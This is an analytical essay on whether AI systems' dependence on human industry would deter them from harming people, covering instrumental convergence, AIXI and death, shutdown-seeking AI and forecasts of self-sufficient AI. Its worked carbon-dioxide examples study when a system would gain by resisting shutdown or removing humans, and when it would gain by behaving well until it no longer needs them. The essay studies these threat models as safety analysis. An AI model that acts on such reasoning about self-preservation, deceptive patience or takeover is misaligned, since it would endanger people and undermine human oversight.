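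On LessWrong, a critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. According to the paper's argument, she isn't irrational if she doesn't press the button, because she works on the wall for as long as she has the goal. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and can't get one without pressing the button.

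The critic seems right about Marian, but to predict a machine's behaviour, people need to know how it judges the future, not what rationality requires. A system will protect its current goal if it judges the future by that goal, but not if it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. A commenter in the same discussion notes that the second kind of system would want to give itself a goal that was very easy to achieve.

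The carbon dioxide system evaluates the future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Southan accepts in the discussion that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. The timing argument also seems to apply to survival, since a crushed robot no longer has the goal of fetching coffee. But a robot that didn't avoid lorries would deliver very little coffee, whether or not its behaviour was irrational.

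### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or to change how likely they are. He assumes that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected score, and that nobody knows which outcomes it scores highly. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that adds to its options without removing any. The agent is almost certain to choose a position that improves its ability to pursue every possible goal, as extra money or energy roughly does.

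Most real choices open up some options and close off others, and then it may be impossible to say which position gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can have the power to rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. Or it can have the power to raise any one of them to a 50 per cent chance, which leaves the other three with about 17 per cent each. These are its chances of getting an outcome it likes:

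| Agent | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes all but one) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (likes only one) | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please would choose to rule out the outcome it dislikes, while the other would make its favourite outcome more likely. Someone who knew only that an agent wanted power couldn't predict which option it would choose.

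An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can serve its goal better, so it may accept large sacrifices or risks to gain that power. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of a superhuman system with a good chance of taking control than that of a system with many rivals of similar strength. He doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be random, and he allows that training might make them averse to seeking power.

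### A motive as strong as the goal it serves

A system without drives can therefore acquire a motive to survive, but only as a means to its goal. The coffee robot has a reason to stay on until it delivers the coffee, but it has no such reason if someone else is already bringing it. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, two AIs have the same goal, and the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

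Such a motive can be easier to remove than hunger. In the shutdown tests, clearer instructions stopped most models from resisting. But if a goal takes a century and people can't change it, the system has a reason to keep running throughout. And if the best plan for the air ends with the system's own destruction, the system has no fear of death to make it choose another plan.

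## Whether a system can coherently pursue an outcome that ends its own functioning

Many sceptics think an intelligent system would never choose a plan that ended in its own destruction. People run the power stations, make the chips and repair the cooling, so a system that got rid of them would soon stop. "Murdering all humans is suicide" for such an AI, as AI Impacts puts it. The argument from dependence goes like this:

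1. An AI system runs only while people supply its power, chips and repairs.
2. If people died out, the supplies would end and the system would stop.
3. A goal that leads a system to bring about its own end is incoherent.
4. So no AI system can coherently have a goal that leads it to remove people.

Steps 1 and 2 describe present technology well. Step 3 is about goals in general, and whether it is true depends on what "incoherent" means.

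### Three charges of incoherence

Someone who calls a goal incoherent could be making any of these charges:

- *Contradiction:* no possible state of the world would meet the goal.
- *Self-defeat:* something could meet the goal, but the system's plan would prevent it.
- *Self-harm:* the plan may well work, but the system acts against its own interest because it stops existing.

A system told to eliminate all people and then have a person certify the result would have a contradictory goal. Human extinction alone is a coherent goal, since the Earth had no people for more than four billion years. So is a world with no computers and 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, which was roughly the state of the world in 1750.

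The objection that killing everyone would be self-defeating is serious for some goals. If a chatbot's only terminal goal is to answer people's questions, it would have none left to answer. But whether the objection applies depends on the goal and on what the system can do without people, so it can't support a conclusion about every goal.

The word "suicide" implies self-harm, which makes sense for an animal because hunger and fear give it a standing motive to stay alive. The sceptical argument starts from the premise that AI systems have no such motive. If that is right, a system that stops running loses only the further progress it would have made towards its goal. A sceptic could reply that a system's interests are just its goals. Harming itself would then mean defeating its own goals, and whether stopping does that depends on the particular goal. Alternatively, the sceptic could grant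 that a capable system would want to keep running. Its dependence on people might then deter it from harming them, but it would also have a motive to resist being switched off, which the sceptic set out to rule out.

AI Impacts avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI has long-term goals. It says that without such goals, the argument from dependence wouldn't apply, but there would also be less reason to expect the AI to seek control over resources. This is reasonable, but a system with a long-term goal doesn't always need to last a long time.

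### Outcome goals and continuing goals

A soldier holds a bridge so the rest of his company can escape, knowing he will die there. He wants to live, but he cares more about the others escaping. If they do, his plan has worked, and we would ordinarily call his goal coherent.

A honeybee that stings a bear leaves its barbed sting in the bear's skin and dies of the injury, but it may save the hive. The bee doesn't need to understand this. Natural selection gave animals their survival motives, but it sometimes favours an act that kills the animal. It favoured this one because stinging helped the bee's relatives reproduce.

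The soldier has an *outcome goal*, which can be met whether or not he survives. A lighthouse keeper who wants to keep the lamp lit has a *continuing goal*, which is met only while he or a successor keeps working. For the carbon dioxide system, lowering the level to 280 parts per million is an outcome goal, and holding it there is a continuing goal.

An outcome goal still gives a system a reason to keep running until the outcome no longer depends on it. If the soldier dies before his company reaches the bridge, he has failed. A system that depends on people for supplies therefore has to finish its work, or leave behind something that will, before those supplies run out.

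AI Impacts acknowledges that people sometimes commit murder-suicide, and says an AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would risk doing the same, but regards this as less of a problem than killing for power. Such acts are rare among humans partly because most people badly want to live, a restraint that a system without drives wouldn't have.

### Stopping as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses how an ideal reinforcement learner would treat its own death. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, and some close relatives. The probabilities AIXI assigns to what it will observe next can add up to less than 100 per cent. For example, it might assign 60 per cent to a green light and 30 per cent to a red one, leaving 10 per cent unassigned. The paper interprets the missing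 10 per cent as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it no longer observes or does anything. It proves that an agent that maximises expected reward will behave as if it had a 10 per cent chance of entering a state where it gets zero reward for ever.

Suppose an agent receives the same reward, r, at every step while it runs, and values each step's reward at nine-tenths of the one before:

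value of running = r + 0.9r + 0.81r + ... = r ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10r

value of stopping = 0

| Reward at each step | Value of running | Value of stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Keep running |
| −0.1 | −1 | 0 | Stop |

The only difference between the two rows is that every reward is 0.2 lower in one of them. In most models of reinforcement learning, this wouldn't affect the agent's choices, because every plan would lose the same amount. Here it reverses the choice, because stopping is still worth zero.

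Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that knows how its environment works, the sign of its rewards affects whether it ends its own functioning. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly end its functioning at once, as long as it expects more reward from another action. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They warn that nobody could build the agents they study and that real systems may behave differently.

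An engineer could make this change to the carbon dioxide system without noticing. One scoring rule gives the system a point each year for every part per million below 420, while another deducts a point each year for every part per million above 280. Both rules give higher scores for lower carbon dioxide, and their scores always differ by 140. Under the first rule, the system earns nothing at the start and up to 140 points a year later, so it has a reason to keep running. Under the second, it loses 140 points a year at the start and can never score above zero, so an agent of the kind Martin and colleagues describe would prefer to stop immediately.

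The value of zero is a modelling choice. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than collecting reward. With such goals, if the missing probability stands for death, someone has to decide how much a history that ends is worth. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches the chance of death, and they suggest that it could instead represent ignorance.

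In one example, an agent can choose at each step between a safe action that earns 1 point and a risky one that earns 2 points but has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before the agent receives them. The first step counts for half, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 point and always taking the risk is worth two-thirds, so the agent plays safe. But if its goal also gave more than a third of a point for a history that ended, always taking the risk would be worth more, because it is bound to end everything eventually.

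An ordinary reward learner can't pursue an outcome that occurs only after it stops functioning, because only the rewards it receives count. If the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations add up to less than one, the missing probability can be read as its chance of dying. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the missing probability can also represent the end of the world, so the agent's calculations could treat its own death and the end of the world as the same event. A system with a goal about outcomes has to evaluate the state of the world, including what it expects to happen after it stops.

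### An AI whose only goal is to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an AI whose only terminal goal is to shut down. To get useful work from it, people would keep its off-button in a locked safe and give it access in return for completing tasks. If it learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe instead of harming anyone.

They argue that the goal of shutting down avoids the endless checking that can follow from a goal such as making a thousand paperclips. An AI can never be completely certain that it counted the paperclips correctly. But if it is still thinking, it can be certain that it hasn't shut down, and once it has shut down it can't check anything.

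Step 3 of the argument from dependence implies that an AI's goal of ending its own existence is incoherent, which it plainly isn't. But the goal may not be safe. Goldstein and Robinson warn in a footnote that the AI might decide that the best way to end its own existence would also destroy a large part of the population. It might also consider itself identical with all its copies, and try to destroy the whole world to eliminate them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar proposal, in which the AI does useful work only as a second-best goal if it fails to shut down. He also worries that it might shut itself down by "blowing up the world", and wants its goal to specify that it should stop quickly and with little effect on anything else. If people switch off AIs that misbehave, an AI that wants to be switched off also has a reason to misbehave.

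An AI that destroyed the world in this way would have no motive to survive and no terminal goal about people. The way it pursued its goal would still conflict with human survival. Its dependence on people would give it no reason to spare them, because losing their support would help it stop functioning.

Conitzer also imagines people coming to rely on such an AI, perhaps for their lives, before it finds a way to shut down. The danger would then come from their dependence on the AI.

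### When removing people would serve the goal

The carbon dioxide system shows how much the wording of a goal matters. Suppose its terminal goal is to *hold* carbon dioxide in the air at 280 parts per million, and it values every year of success equally. While people are around, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they will switch it off, so it can expect to run for 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 years. Without people, its stored fuel and spare parts would last five years. Later, machines might be able to do all the upkeep, which would cut the yearly chance of stopping to 0.1 per cent. All these figures are made up.

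| Situation | Expected years of running |
|---|---|
| With people | 100 |
| Without people, using stored supplies | 5 |
| Without people, with machines doing the upkeep | 1,000 |

The sceptics are right about this system for as long as it relies on stored supplies. Even an attempt to remove people that was certain to succeed would cut its running time from 100 years to five, so the plan would defeat the goal. But once machines can do the upkeep, success is worth 1,000 years. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and failure is worth nothing, then removing people is the better plan when:

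p × 1,000 > 100, so p > 10%

This threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the system values each year 5 per cent less than the one before, running with people is worth about 16.8 years and running without them about 19.6, so trying to remove them is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 86 per cent. The system might also have the less violent option of making itself popular with its operators. If that reduced the yearly risk of shutdown to 0.2 per cent, the system could expect to run for 500 years with people, and removing them would be worthwhile only with a better than even chance of success.

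The system might also do better to delay its attempt. Suppose an attempt would have a 20 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance in ten years. Attempting now is worth 200 expected years, while waiting is worth about 823, even allowing for the chance that someone switches the system off in the meantime. Years of good behaviour from a system that still needs people would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them.

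Now suppose the goal is to *lower* carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million once. The system has a 30 per cent chance of managing this with people around, because they keep burning fuel and may cancel the project. Without them, its chance is 90 per cent, although it will stop running soon afterwards. If it can be sure of removing people, it does better by removing them. If the attempt might fail, and failure would end the project, then removing people is the better plan when:

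p × 90% > 30%, so p > one in three

How long the system lasts matters here only if it affects the 90 per cent. A planted forest goes on growing when nobody is there, but a machine that filters the air needs repairs. If the work needed forty years of maintenance, the chance of success without people might be only 5 per cent, and the system would do better to keep them. So dependence can protect people from a system with an outcome goal too, but only while the system needs them to finish the job. Both calculations assume that the system doesn't value people's lives. If it valued them enough, it wouldn't remove people however good the odds were.

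### Systems that misjudge their dependence

A system's need for people can restrain it only if the system takes that need into account. AIXI doesn't represent the machine it runs on, and it plans as if it will keep choosing the best available action until the end of its planning period, whatever happens to its hardware. The reference entry *Anvil Problem* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison between AIXI and someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his own mind.

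AIXI can still give some probability to its observations coming to an end, which is how Martin and colleagues define death. But it learns from experience, so it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. After surviving twenty steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at about 11 per cent, even if that is the world it is in. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that AIXI becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. A data-centre system that learned only from its own experience could become overconfident in the same way if it had never lost power.

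*The Problem with AIXI* describes a remedy suggested by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. A person watches the agent and lowers its reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil or wanders towards a volcano. This could work for gradual dangers that the trainer foresees, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to teach a system about a world without people.

Other researchers have tried to make AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter show that the most direct version can fail to learn even a world in which each observation copies its last action, if someone chooses the actions to mislead it. A standard correction to its probabilities solves this problem for worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter think another version, which can reason about agents as powerful as itself, is an excellent approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

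Language models are unlikely to be ignorant in exactly the way AIXI is, because their training data includes a great deal about power stations and chip factories. But a model could know that data centres need people and still make a plan that ignores this. Heylighen similarly expects an AI's electricity supply to play no part in its decisions. A model could also overestimate how well it would cope without people. AI Impacts argues that a careful system would have to test whether it could rebuild its whole supply chain before killing anyone, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying.

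This is a good reason to think that a careful system would hold back and that people would get some warning, but it offers no such reassurance about a careless system. If a system believes it can run alone for 1,000 years when its supplies will last only five, it may kill everyone and then stop five years later, which would be a mistake even by its own standard.

### Handing the goal to a successor

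A system with a continuing goal may also accept its own end if another system will take over that goal. *Anvil Problem* notes that an advanced AI might create a new generation of AI without regard for its own destruction, as long as the new system serves its goals better. The carbon dioxide system's goal is for the air to stay at 280 parts per million, so it has no reason to do the job itself if another system will.

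A successor that runs in the same data centres needs the same people, so creating one doesn't by itself remove the dependence. The successor has to need people less, for instance because robots can repair it. The first system also has to be confident that the successor will have the same goal. If the successor would run for 1,000 years but has only a 5 per cent chance of sharing the first system's goal about carbon dioxide, the expected time spent pursuing that goal is 50 years, and the first system would do better to keep running for its own 100.

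### How close AI is to running without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone called *self-sufficient AI* in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems would reach it if they and the machines that support them could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died. The systems would have to keep the power on, mine quartz, turn it into chips, build data centres, repair the robots that did all this, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Present systems are nowhere near this. Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She agrees with the sceptics that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this milestone would also bring about their own end.

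*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation, compares the forecasts of Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra points out that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and thinks software is the main thing holding them back. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way behind, especially the hands, and that cost and repairs will matter even more. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't much use if only a person can replace it. Six years earlier, Lee had seen small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still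 haven't.

Lee also imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Data-centre chips wear out within a few years, so an AI facing the same delay could lose its hardware long before it learned to make replacements. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI systems on this knowledge first, and that more intelligent systems would learn the rest faster by trial and error.

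These forecasts are informed guesses. Cotra guesses that keeping the present AI population running takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of production and count them. Neither she nor Lee thinks AI can do without people today, but both think it probably will be able to one day. If they are right, step 1 of the argument from dependence is true now but won't stay true.

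An AI that relied on 10,000 technicians would have a reason to keep them alive, but that dependence would give it no reason to spare the other eight billion people. Lee doubts that the number of people an AI needs could fall so low while it still needed anyone, since somebody has to be on hand at every mine and telephone pole for the jobs robots can't do. Cotra worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few willing or coerced helpers. She also thinks AI systems might take over the world while they still needed people for physical work.

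A research team at RAND, an American policy institute, also treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that pose the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
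- the ability to carry on without human support

To cause human extinction, an AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed, because some people would survive the collapse. If Vermeer is right, an AI that brought down civilisation and then stopped for lack of power would probably leave survivors. An AI's dependence on society for power would then protect better against extinction than against a catastrophe that killed most people. Such a catastrophe might be enough for a system whose goal was cleaner air, but not for one whose terminal goal was human extinction.

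Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI needn't hurry. Once people had lost control, they would probably never get it back, so the AI could take as long as it needed to become self-sufficient. But an AI that needed tens of millions of workers until then would have to keep control of all of them, and they could do it a lot of damage by refusing to work.

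### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, which seems to offer sceptics some further support, and Boudry adds that viruses often become less deadly over time. One might expect similar restraint from an AI that depends on human industry.

Parasites that spare their hosts do so because of natural selection, not foresight. A strain that kills its hosts too quickly has less time to spread, and as hosts become scarce it finds fewer new ones to infect. A strain that wiped out its only host species would die out too. This restraint comes from many rounds of selection in many separate populations, and an AI that acted once across the whole world would have no such history. Boudry himself argues that people have domesticated AI and never selected it for survival, so he can't expect today's systems to have this restraint. His comparison works better for the AIs he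 had in mind, feral ones that have copied themselves and competed for many generations.

A parasite can kill a large share of its hosts without wiping out the population. It also depends less on one host species if it can live on another. An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories would similarly depend less on humans.
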